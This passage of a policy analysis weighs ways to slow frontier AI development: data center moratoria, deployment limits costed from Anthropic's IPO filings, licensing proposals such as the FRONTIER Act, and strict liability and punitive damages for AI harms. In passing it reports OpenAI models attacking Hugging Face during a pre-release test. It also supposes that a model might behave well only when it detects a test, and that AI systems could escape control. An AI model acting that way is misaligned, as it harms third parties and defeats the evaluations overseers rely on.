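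Some of the dispute was about Sanders's aims. Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* criticized the bill but accepted that his concern about AI safety was sincere. A reader objected that the article had not addressed the strongest version of the proposal, since the bill opens with warnings about human extinction as well as lost jobs. The author replied in Asterisk's comments that she had deliberately looked at his public statement, which led with electricity costs, the environment and jobs. But his public messages were mixed. The press release from his office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, begins by describing a pause "to ensure the safety of humanity".

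In *The Sanders-AOC Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Add Up*, Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposes the bill, accused the sponsors of choosing a moratorium first and then collecting enough different fears to win support for it. A broad coalition can pass measures that a narrow one cannot, and the November ballots showed how popular limits on data centers are. But a broad coalition may also accept a settlement that satisfies only some of its members. If AI companies agreed to pay for their own electricity and protect local water, many voters might drop their opposition, and people worried about superintelligence would have gained only the months of delay until then.

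The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, warned that a moratorium on construction "risks rationing access to digital services" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). This is a real drawback of slowing frontier AI by blocking data centers, because a ban also restricts hospitals and banks, and the leading AI developers can outbid most of them for the compute that remains. A limit on each AI company's total compute would target frontier AI more directly, but it needs federal law and inspectors, while a county can refuse a building permit now.

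## Would restricting deployment cut off the money for training?

A construction ban makes compute scarce for everyone, whereas restrictions on deployment are meant to reduce the money AI developers have to buy it. A government could bar the sale of frontier models, delay each release, or prohibit particular uses, such as agents that write software unsupervised. The argument is that sales, and the expectation of more sales, fund the chips needed to train the next model, so limiting use should slow training.

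Until this autumn, outsiders had to rely mostly on leaked figures to test this argument. On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published a prospectus for its initial public offering (IPO). US rules require a prospectus to include audited annual accounts, but Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the figures for 2026 are unaudited.

### How much of the bill customers pay

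The table combines Anthropic's 2025 results from Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026), its 2026 results from Periodista Digital's *Anthropic se prepara para salir a bolsa tras crecer un 1200 %* (2026), and OpenAI's leaked 2025 accounts, as reported in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

| | Revenue | Operating costs | Share of costs covered by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1 billion | $34.0 billion | 38% |
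| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.6 billion | $12.7 billion | 36% |
| Anthropic, January to September 2026 | $33.2 billion | $34.5 billion | 96% |

In 2025, investors paid most of the costs at both companies. At Anthropic, at least, customers have paid nearly all of the costs this year, so training now depends on them far more than it did a year ago. Anthropic's compute spending fell as a share of revenue from 201% in the first half of 2025 to 55% a year later, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

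By the end of June, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion from investors and still held $131.7 billion, as Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. It needs the reserve because it has promised to buy far more compute than it uses today. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) puts its purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027.

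Companies sign these contracts in the expectation of future customers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports that Amodei said in a podcast early this year that a company could go bankrupt if it planned for tenfold annual growth and got fivefold. A restriction could therefore slow training without reducing today's revenue, if it made companies expect fewer customers and order fewer chips. But Anthropic buys much of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so a restriction imposed now would mainly reduce the compute it receives from about the end of 2027.

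Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that training, research and internal use took at least 66% of Anthropic's compute in the first half of 2026. Paying customers used at most 27%, and free users at most another 7%. So if Anthropic had less money for chips, much of the cut would probably fall on training and research.

### Halving one company's revenue

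If a rule halved Anthropic's revenue, the company would lose about $34 billion a year, based on its third-quarter pace of about $68 billion a year. The table is based on three assumptions: revenue would otherwise have stayed level, the compute bill is the $70.7 billion already due, and the costs of serving customers and paying sales partners take the same share of revenue as in the first half of 2026. Figures are rounded and in billions of dollars a year.

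| | No restriction | Revenue halved, investors hold steady | Revenue halved, investors withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 68 | 34 | 34 |
| Compute for customers and free users | 13 | 6 | 6 |
| Compute for training, research and internal use | 58 | 64 | 10 |
| Partner fees and marketing | 11 | 5 | 5 |
| Staff and other costs | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Needed from savings or investors | 26 | 54 | 0 |

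If investors stay willing to fund the company, it keeps every chip it has ordered and covers the $54 billion gap with their money. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. The share sale in November brought in another $91 billion, according to The Standard's *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?* (2026). Together, these funds would cover the gap for more than four years at this rate, or a little under three if compute costs rose to the $103 billion a year that Tom's Hardware estimates for the five largest deals once suppliers deliver the full capacity.

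The last column shows a company that has to fund itself from revenue alone. Its research compute falls nearly sixfold, from $58 billion to $10 billion. At the growth rates used earlier, that would set it back about eight months, or 13 if algorithmic research slowed in step. Anthropic would not reach this point as soon as investors lost faith, because shareholders can sell their shares but cannot take back the money the company has already raised. The column better describes a company with little cash, or Anthropic after several bad years.

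Even then, Anthropic could not cut its compute so quickly. It owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimum payments whether or not it uses their chips. The easiest large contract to leave is the one with SpaceXAI, which will cost about $3.1 billion a month. Either side can end that contract on 90 days' notice from early 2027. If Anthropic went bankrupt, its suppliers would rent the chips to someone else, quite possibly a rival AI developer.

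A rule would also have to be broad to halve revenue. Anthropic says it lacks the compute to meet demand, so if a government banned a tenth of present uses, waiting customers might take up the freed capacity, and revenue would hardly fall. A narrow rule could still do financial harm if it affected the customers who bring in the most revenue. Muppidi and Hirsch note in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business* that five customers provide about a quarter of the company's revenue and that many customers can leave at any time. Much of the company's growth comes from businesses that use Claude to write software, so restrictions on coding agents would probably cost it more than restrictions on medical or legal advice.

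### Chips that stop serving customers

In the middle column of the table, research compute rises from $58 billion to $64 billion. The company has already paid for the chips, so its researchers can use them when customers stop. This is the main argument against restricting deployment as a way to slow training.

Under a complete ban on outside use, Anthropic could have raised the research share of its compute from about 66% to 100% in the first half of 2026. This increase of roughly 50% would have equaled about two months of normal progress, or three if algorithmic research sped up too. The switch would be fairly easy, because much of post-training uses the same kind of computing as answering customers.

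The gain is immediate and happens only once, while the loss of revenue builds gradually as old contracts run out and the company signs fewer new ones. A ban on deployment could therefore bring the Automated Coder forward if it is due in 2027, but would more likely delay it if it is due in 2030, because the company would have had time to run short of money.

The AI Futures Project relies on the opposite rule, a minimum share of compute for outside customers. At Anthropic, a 70% minimum would roughly double outside users' share of compute and cut the share for research and internal use from two-thirds to less than a third.

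Limiting the share of computing capacity allowed for research works from the first day, but it leaves companies richer. If Anthropic could sell the additional capacity at its current prices, its revenue would double, and it could buy more chips. The government would have to keep lowering the limit, or growth in total capacity would gradually offset the smaller share.

A government cannot apply both policies to the same chips. Requiring deployment takes auditors inside each company. Restricting deployment is much easier to enforce, because the government mostly needs to watch what companies sell, but the delay comes late and may start with a burst of research. The government could combine parts of the two policies by keeping the newest models off the market and requiring companies to use most of their chips to serve older ones. Or it could make companies switch off the chips that a restriction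 frees, which would also require inspectors.

### Models that never go on sale

A restriction on sales also leaves companies free to use their strongest models themselves. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", which means using its models to build better ones. Rijo reports that in November the company told investors it may "imminently" meet its own definition of AI dramatically accelerating progress. A ban on releasing new models would not prevent this internal use and could encourage it, because companies can still use a model they cannot sell to help design its successor.

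Investors might pay for such work if they expected the company to sell its results eventually. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, reached a valuation of $32 billion in 2025 without having released a product. But that valuation is small compared with Anthropic's compute bill, and investors would be less patient if the law set no date for lifting the restriction.

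Lawmakers could extend the restriction to internal use by counting it as deployment. But they would then lose most of the practical advantage of regulating sales, because inspectors would have to see what a company does with its own models. Keeping models off the market would at least leave rivals less to distill.

### Companies with other income

Some developers don't depend on revenue from AI to pay for training. Google and Meta can use their advertising income, and Google, Amazon and Microsoft can use their income from cloud computing. Anthropic warns investors that many of its competitors for compute have "significantly greater financial resources", according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026). A general restriction on selling AI models would therefore hurt Anthropic and OpenAI most, and could put Google or Meta in the lead. If the restriction also covered the AI in search engines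 and social networks, it would cost Google and Meta something, but both had very profitable advertising businesses before they had chatbots.

The large companies also fund the smaller ones. Google has invested about $23 billion in Anthropic and promised $20 billion more if Anthropic meets performance targets. Amazon has invested about $18 billion and promised up to $15 billion more. If Anthropic's deployment were restricted, both could keep funding it for strategic reasons. But the restriction could hurt them too, because Anthropic is one of their biggest customers. It has committed about $121 billion to Google's cloud alone, and if it couldn't pay, Google would have less profit to put into its own training.

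A government can pay for training without any customers. If the American or Chinese government came to see frontier AI mainly as a military project, restrictions on commercial use would have little effect on the project's budget. Chinese start-ups are more exposed to lost sales, since they already have trouble raising capital, but an American rule would not stop them from selling their models at home or to most of the world.

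### What past restrictions did

Italy's data protection authority forced OpenAI to withdraw ChatGPT from the country at the end of March 2023. OpenAI restored the service four weeks later, after changing its privacy information and controls. In June 2024, Meta postponed the European launch of its AI assistant after regulators objected, and it did not launch the assistant there until March 2025. Meanwhile, Meta finished and released the largest version of Llama 3.1. Neither case cost the company much revenue, since ChatGPT had customers in other countries and Meta earns most of its money from advertising.

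In February this year, the Trump administration restricted Anthropic by designating it a supply chain risk in a dispute over military use of Claude. Anthropic has challenged the designation in court, with mixed results so far. Its revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second, so other customers more than made up for any business it lost.

Withholding a model has not stopped training either, since OpenAI resumed training within days of the news that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

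All of these restrictions were narrow or short. No government has kept a leading developer's models from most of their users for a year, so there is no direct evidence of what a broad restriction would do. These cases do suggest that a restriction in one country, or for one group of customers, has little effect on training while demand elsewhere is growing this fast.

### The fall in AI shares

Investors' expectations can change much faster than revenue. On 5 November, two days after the midterm elections, the technology-heavy Nasdaq-100 stock index was on course to lose more than $2 trillion in value. Although no new law had passed, investors feared that the Democrats' victory would slow the building of AI infrastructure, and analysts at the bank UBS thought construction pauses could put at risk about 30% of the data center capacity expected in 2028, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm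 clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026).

The fall had worsened by 25 November, when the main index of chip companies was more than 43% below its June record and Anthropic's shares had dropped as low as $73.85, 11% below the price it had sold them for the week before (CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026)). As well as politics, investors were worried about inflation, new tariffs, the industry's growing debts, and turmoil at Nvidia, where Jensen Huang resigned and then returned.

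The leading developers could still raise money. Anthropic had to accept a lower valuation than it might have had in October, when some investors cut their estimates from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week (*Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026)). The top of the price range it set in November valued the company at about $1.02 trillion, but it sold its shares above that range, at $83 each, and raised $91 billion. Orders for equipment also held up. Dell raised its annual forecasts for the third time this year, although its shares still fell.

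The companies in most trouble are those that borrow to build data centers and rent them out. The yield on bonds due in 2031 from CoreWeave, one of the largest, rose to almost 18%. The cost of insuring the debts of CoreWeave, Oracle, Alphabet and SpaceX against default reached record levels, according to Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout*. If a company borrowed the whole cost of a one-gigawatt data center, about $30 billion, at 18%, it would owe $5.4 billion a year in interest, which few projects could afford.

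This could affect AI developers through their suppliers. Anthropic has agreed to rent up to $86 billion of computing from two suppliers, Nscale and Lambda, over seven or eight years. It has also arranged for separate companies to borrow tens of billions of dollars, buy chips and rent them to it, with the chip designer Broadcom backing the debt. If lenders refused to finance these deals, some of the chips Anthropic is counting on would arrive late or not at all, though it would not run out of cash.

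If tighter lending cut the growth of training compute from 5x to 2.5x for one year, it would delay frontier AI by about three months under the earlier formula, or five if algorithmic research slowed in proportion. There is no sign of a cut that large yet. Anthropic's total commitments rose slightly, from $895.4 billion to $900.9 billion, between the versions of its prospectus it filed on 2 and 10 November.

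To cut funding for training by restricting deployment, a government would have to convince investors that restrictions were coming and would last. Unlike most measures, this could work before a law took effect, but the government could not control the result. Markets might recover within weeks, or lenders might abandon the weaker companies and leave more chips for the strongest. Shareholders have little direct power to make Anthropic spend less, because the founders keep 50.1% of the votes on most matters, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

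## Can licensing slow development without stopping it?

A deployment restriction slows training only if it leaves developers short of money. Licensing can cause delay directly, however much money a developer has.

A license forbids an activity until an authority approves it. Several similar rules are weaker because a developer can comply with all of them while it keeps working. Registration puts a developer or a model on an official list. Reporting requires the developer to disclose plans, test results or accidents. In an outside audit, an independent organization checks the developer's claims.

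The difference between reporting and licensing matters most when officials do nothing. A developer can go ahead with a model even if nobody reads its report, but it has to wait if nobody decides on its license application.

### A 90-day review before release or before training

Suppose a company trains frontier models one after another, spending six months on each and releasing it as soon as it is finished. A regulator then introduces a 90-day review (about three months) of every finished model. If the company needs a license only to release a model, it trains the next one during the review, but if it needs a license to train, it cannot start the next run until the regulator has approved the last model. The table shows the month when the company finishes and releases each model.

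| Model | No review | License to release | License to train |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Finished and released in month 6 | Finished in 6, released in 9 | Finished in 6, released in 9 |
| Second | 12 | Finished in 12, released in 15 | Finished in 15, released in 18 |
| Third | 18 | Finished in 18, released in 21 | Finished in 24, released in 27 |
| Fourth | 24 | Finished in 24, released in 27 | Finished in 33, released in 36 |

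Under the license to release, customers get every model three months late, but the company builds each one on schedule and can use it internally in the meantime. Under the license to train, the fourth model is finished nine months late, and the delay grows with each further model.

Nine months is an upper estimate because it assumes that the company gains nothing while it waits. Its chips and methods would keep improving, so a later run would start from a better position. If progress came only from those inputs, and no model helped to build the next, the license would just make runs less frequent. An improvement would go unused for an average of 4.5 months before the next run started, instead of three, a delay of about six weeks however long the rule lasted. The actual delay would be between six weeks and nine months, and would get closer to nine months as companies relied more on each model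 to build its successor. A nine-month delay would be longer than the current American lead over China.

The delay also depends on what the regulator examines. If it reviews only a plan for the next run, the company can apply three months early and lose no time. A review of how a finished model behaves cannot start until the model exists. Companies also train several models at once, so the law would have to specify which run must wait for which review.

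### What the present laws can delay

No law in the United States or the European Union requires developers to get permission before they train or release a frontier model. China has something close to a licensing requirement for release. Since August 2023, companies there have had to pass a security assessment and register many generative AI services before offering them to the public. Chinese developers have still stayed within months of American ones, as one would expect if the rule mostly delays customers' access rather than development.

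Under the EU's AI Act, developers must notify the European Commission of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, then assess and reduce the risks. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model, fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide revenue, and order the developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. Such an order could keep a model from European customers for a long time, but it wouldn't stop the developer from training models in California.

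California's SB 53, in force since January, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents, and publish a report on each new frontier model by the time it is released. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) groups Illinois's SB 315 with these two as closely related laws. Laws on transparency, audits and incident reporting have no approval step, so they directly delay a release only by the time it takes to finish the paperwork, which a company can do while testing the model.

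SB 53 could cause more delay if a company committed in its framework to stop at a certain level of risk, because the law makes the company follow what it publishes. But the company writes the framework and can change it if it publishes its reasons.

Trahan, a Democrat, and her Republican colleague Jay Obernolte circulated a broader draft in June and introduced the federal FRONTIER Act on 23 July. It would apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Large developers would have to register, publish a framework and pay for a yearly audit. The very largest would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether their safeguards were good enough. The government would therefore license the auditors but not the models. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) lets each developer decide, through its own framework, whether to release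 a model or use it internally.

The bill can delay a model only through the commerce secretary's emergency orders. A provisional order, based on a preliminary finding, expires after 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only with a new finding. Back to back, the two orders could delay a model for 135 days. But they would apply to one developer, so its rivals could continue. The secretary would also have to justify the order at a hearing.

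The fine for defying an order is up to $10 million a day. Over a year that is at most $3.65 billion, about 5% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter pace. A company might be willing to pay that, though willful violations would also be crimes. The limit for ordinary violations is a tenth as high.

Trahan said in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that the bill would protect the public "without slowing the innovation that keeps America competitive". As introduced, it would have stopped states from adding their own requirements on transparency, audits and incident reporting, but she has since begun to rewrite it. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the version she summarized on 19 November would let more protective state laws survive, so a state could in principle add a license. Lau and colleagues report that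 the new version also adds disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, and that Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes.

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June, offers a voluntary review. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), developers can give the government access to a model with advanced hacking abilities for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* points out that ordinary customers can wait longer, because the public usually gets a model after those partners.

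The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a licensing requirement for developing or releasing them. Officials therefore cannot use the order to create one, but Congress could still pass a licensing law.

### Proposals for an actual license

Democratic Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act would license companies as well as models. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), an AI company worth at least $1 billion would need Congress's approval to operate, and reapproval every ten years. High-risk systems would have to demonstrate safety in isolated government facilities and get federal approval before release.

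This model-by-model approval is a license to release, so it would mostly delay customers' access. The charter could stop a company entirely, because the company could not legally operate if Congress failed to agree on its charter. The proposal is still a framework without bill text, and it doesn't define "AI company." The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would control models more strictly, because its reviews would begin before development.

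Most other proposals let a model go ahead unless officials find a danger:

- Anthropic has sent Congress a draft bill under which only the Commerce Department could try to block a model, and only by asking a federal judge. It would have to show a near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).
- The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that it covers only systems offered to others and excludes incidents in structured testing. The attack on Hugging Face began in a test of an unreleased model, so it might not have counted.
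- The planned SAFE AI Act, announced in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), combines safety frameworks and incident reports with emergency authority to stop a dangerous model.

| Measure | Status | Permission needed in advance | Power to hold up a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | No | Restriction or withdrawal, in the EU only |
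| SB 53 and RAISE Act | SB 53 in force, RAISE from January | No | None, apart from the company's own framework |
| Executive Order 14409 | In force | No | Up to 30 days, if the company agrees |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill under revision | No | 135 days, then renewable |
| National AI Charter Act | Framework only | Yes, to operate and to release high-risk systems | Until approval |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bill in committee | Yes, after an initial pause | Until approval |

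### What drug and reactor licensing suggest

American drug regulation licenses both testing and sale. Before the first human trial, a company files its plan with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The trial can begin after 30 days unless the FDA objects. After the trials, the company needs approval to sell the drug. The FDA aims to decide within ten months of accepting an application for review if the drug is a standard new one, or within six months if it promises a major improvement.

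According to the US Government Accountability Office, the FDA's median approval time for standard drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001, after Congress let the agency charge companies fees and hire more reviewers. But human trials typically take six or seven years, so even when reviews were slower, most of the delay came from producing the evidence the FDA requires. An AI license that required six months of monitored internal use would likewise cause more delay than one that gave officials 90 days to review a company's existing test results.

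The comparison with drug approval fails in two respects. Drug trials compare patients with a control group, but there is no agreed test for whether an AI system will escape its developer's control. Withholding approval of a drug also protects the public because a drug mostly harms people who take it, whereas an AI model can do harm before anyone approves it, as OpenAI's models did in July.

Nuclear licensing is closer to a license to train, because a company needs permission before it builds the reactor. Southern Company's nuclear subsidiary applied in March 2008 to build and run two reactors at Vogtle, in Georgia. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved them 46 months later, in February 2012. It was the commission's first license for new reactors since 1978. At the growth rates used earlier, an AI developer that waited 46 months would fall behind by a factor of about 30,000 in effective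 compute. A country that imposed this delay alone would be halting its own AI development and giving up its lead.

But licensing was only one reason the US built so few reactors. The first new Vogtle reactor entered service in July 2023, more than 11 years after getting its license. Two similar reactors in South Carolina got their license in March 2012, but their owners abandoned them in 2017 because of soaring costs. A four-year review is also a modest part of the time it takes to complete a reactor, but it would far outlast a frontier training run, which takes months.

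Governments have shortened reviews of both nuclear reactors and AI models when the reviews seemed too slow. In May 2025, Trump ordered the nuclear regulator to decide on new reactors within 18 months. The AI order came under similar pressure before anyone had used it. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that its May draft gave the government 90 days with a model, and Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that David Sacks secured the cut to 30. Industry will probably lobby against any licensing delay for as long as it lasts.

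### Do licenses protect the largest companies?

When Sam Altman asked senators in May 2023 for an agency to license the most powerful models, critics suspected him of trying to keep out smaller rivals. A large company can spread the cost of lawyers, tests and auditors over far more revenue than a start-up can.

Lawmakers can reduce this advantage by exempting small developers. The FRONTIER Act's audits apply only to companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, and its continuous assessments start at $10 billion. Anyone who can pay for a frontier training run can probably afford an auditor. But a long review is a greater burden for a newcomer, which has no revenue from older products while it waits.

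Having fewer frontier developers would also make inspection easier, which would help people who want a slowdown. The greater danger is that those few companies would shape the rules. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes an OpenAI proposal to write the California, New York and Illinois rules into federal law and then block states from adding their own. Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws, and neither proposal would make a company wait for permission.

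Officials with discretion can also favor particular companies. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI and Cybersecurity* points out that the order gives no criteria for choosing the trusted partners who get early access. A licensing agency would need published standards and a right of appeal, or it could reward companies for political loyalty.

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act lets officials raise its compute threshold but not lower it. The law would therefore miss a growing number of capable models as better algorithms reduced the compute needed to train them.

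### Could regulators judge a model?

AI companies know more about their models than any agency does and pay far higher salaries. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* criticizes the bill for doing little to set up the office that would run it. The June draft would have given the Commerce Department's AI testing center $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). That is $100 million a year, less than Anthropic spent on an average day in the first nine months of 2026.

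A weak agency could cause either too much delay or too little. It might let applications pile up, as the FDA did before it could charge fees, or approve whatever companies sent because it could not find the flaws. Jayapal's proposal follows the FDA's solution by funding the regulator from charter fees. Licensing also eases the agency's work because the developer has to produce the evidence, whereas officials who want to issue an emergency order have to build the case themselves, and quickly.

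### Approval as false assurance

The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and its maker withdrew it in 2004 after a trial found that it raised the risk of heart attacks. An AI license could be even more misleading, because a model might behave well only when it detects a test. Customers and politicians might treat the license as proof of safety and relax other precautions.

The FRONTIER Act's auditors would face this problem. Each developer would choose and pay its own auditor, and injured people could sue a licensed auditor only for willful misconduct. The main checks on a lenient auditor would be the risk of losing its license and the government's power to order a new assessment.

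Supporters of licensing can reply that people are already reassured when a model is on sale, with less evidence than a license would provide. A regulator could also approve a model only for certain uses and a limited time, and require new tests whenever the model changed. These conditions work for a model that runs on the developer's own computers, but not for one whose weights are already public.

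## Can liability and lawsuits add enough friction to matter?

A licensing agency decides before a company goes ahead, while courts usually act after someone has been harmed and asks for money or an order to stop. Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, can still slow development if the threat of lawsuits makes companies take more time. It also needs no new agency, and states, companies and private citizens can sue without waiting for Congress.

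A developer that expects to pay for accidents may test a model for longer before releasing it. An insurer may refuse to cover the developer until it adds safeguards. A judge can issue an injunction that forbids a company to sell a product, use certain data or continue certain work. Even a weak lawsuit takes up staff time during discovery, the stage when each side has to hand over evidence.

### Negligence, strict liability and near misses

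In most American accident claims, the injured person must prove negligence, meaning that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Nobody has settled what reasonable care means for frontier AI. A company that takes the usual precautions may also owe nothing for the risk that remains, however large.

Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it caused even if it was careful. American courts already apply this rule to uncommon activities that stay dangerous even when done carefully, such as blasting with dynamite. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that courts should treat frontier AI development the same way. A company would then have a reason both to take more care and to do less of the risky work. The rule could also affect research directly, because models can cause harm before they are released, as OpenAI's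 did when they attacked Hugging Face during a test.

Weil's second proposal concerns punitive damages, which are payments on top of compensation. Courts mostly reserve them for malicious or reckless conduct. Weil would have courts award them after a small accident that could have been a catastrophe, in proportion to the larger risk. In its simplest form, the award is

D = p · H / q,

where p is the chance of the catastrophe, H is the harm it would do, and q is the chance of a near miss that leaves someone able to sue.

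Suppose that releasing a model carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing a million people. At $10 million per life, the catastrophe would do $10 trillion of harm, so the expected harm is $10 billion. Suppose the release also carries a 1-in-10 chance of a near miss, a minor accident that does $10 million of damage. Another month of testing would halve both risks but cost the company $2 billion in profit. Under ordinary liability, the company expects to pay $1 million for the near miss. Waiting would save it only $500,000 of that, so it releases the model. If the near miss would instead bring a punitive award of $100 billion, waiting would save the company about $5 billion in expected damages, so it waits.

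| Chance of a near miss | Punitive damages needed after one |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | $20 billion |
| 1 in 10 | $100 billion |
| 1 in 100 | $1 trillion |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10 trillion |

Anthropic had nearly $240 billion in cash, investments and credit after its November share sale, so it could pay the second of these awards but not the third. In the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil concedes that his scheme would not deter catastrophes that are seldom preceded by smaller accidents. A company might also suppress the small accidents without making a large one less likely. Weil answers that the award should depend on how closely the two risks are linked, so that a company saves the most by taking precautions that reduce both.

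Judges would have to estimate p and H for a disaster that never happened. Weil calls this a formidable challenge in a commentary for LawAI, a legal research group. He believes state courts could make the change without new legislation. But the US Supreme Court ruled in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. The award in the example is 10,000 times the compensation. Reducing it to nine times would leave $90 million, far too little to make the company wait.

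### Losses too large to pay or insure

Liability cannot make a company pay more than it has. If a developer with $240 billion caused $10 trillion of harm, it could pay only 2.4% of the damages before going bankrupt. If the risk of that catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, the developer's expected loss is $240 million instead of $10 billion. A month of testing that halved the risk would save it $120 million in expected losses, which does not justify giving up $2 billion to do the testing. If the catastrophe killed everyone or left AI systems in control, no court could order payment.

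Compulsory insurance would bring in an insurer with more money than the developer and a reason to check the developer's work beforehand. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil suggests requiring it for both training and deployment. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, he would increase the required coverage as models gained dangerous capabilities.

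The more coverage an insurance requirement demanded, the more delay it would cause. A law that required only the coverage developers already have would change little, while one that required more than insurers would sell would work as a moratorium, because developers could not legally train. Anthropic warned investors that even the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most or all of the AI harms seen so far, but that this expectation does not extend to catastrophes.

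The same paper favors liability that is strict, limited and exclusive for a narrow set of catastrophic accidents. American nuclear power works roughly this way, with reactor operators bearing the liability for a serious accident up to a limit. Each site carries $500 million of insurance, and the industry shares further losses up to a total of about $16 billion. A limit makes the risk insurable, but it also leaves a developer with no financial reason to prevent losses above it. In the example, $16 billion is less than 0.2% of the harm.

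### What copyright has cost

The largest known payment by an AI developer is unrelated to safety. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion for using pirated books. Ropes & Gray's *Anthropic's Landmark Copyright Settlement* (2025) puts this at $3,000 for each of about 500,000 works. A court approved the settlement in July 2026. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Book Settlement Leaves A Wider Copyright Fight Ahead* reports that Anthropic had paid $300 million by the end of 2025 and still owed $1.2 billion at the end of June 2026.

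Anthropic could have owed far more at trial. The law sets damages at $750 to $30,000 per work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. The table applies the highest figure to the 500,000 works in the settlement and compares the amounts with Anthropic's revenue.

| | Amount | Share of 2025 revenue | Time to earn it at the third-quarter 2026 pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid in 2025 | $300 million | 7% | Under 2 days |
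| Whole settlement | $1.5 billion | 33% | 8 days |
| Highest possible damages | $75 billion | 16 times | 13 months |

Obsolete's *Anthropic Faces Potentially “Business-Ending” Copyright Lawsuit* points out that judges often cut such awards, sometimes by orders of magnitude, and are reluctant to bankrupt a major company. But a company that loses usually has to post a bond for the full amount while it appeals, and may have to back the bond with assets of equal value. A verdict could therefore tie up money long before the case ends.

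The settlement probably caused almost no delay. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on computing in 2025. At the earlier growth rates, taking the whole $1.5 billion from that budget would have caused a delay of about a month, or seven weeks if algorithmic research had slowed in proportion. But Anthropic paid only a fifth of the settlement that year, and had just raised $13 billion from investors. Taking the remaining $1.2 billion from its computing budget for the coming year would cause a delay of two to four days.

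The case also didn't stop Anthropic from training on books. The company agreed to destroy the pirated copies, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic to pay $1.5 bn to settle authors' lawsuit*, but the judge had already ruled that training on lawfully purchased books was fair use. Seven million books at $20 each would cost $140 million, less than a day of Anthropic's current revenue.

An order to delete a trained model would do more damage. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) obtained such an order in 2021, requiring the photo app company Everalbum to delete facial recognition models it had built from users' pictures. A frontier developer under a similar order might have to repeat months of training, though it would keep its methods and its chips.

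Other copyright claims could still grow. Music publishers, Reddit and Canadian news companies are suing Anthropic, and some authors left the settlement to sue on their own. Separately, the journalist John Carreyrou and other writers are suing six AI companies individually. They complain that the settlement's $3,000 is only 2% of the legal maximum, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI, xAI, Google sued for training chatbots with 'pirated books'*.

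### Deaths, self-harm and the July break-in

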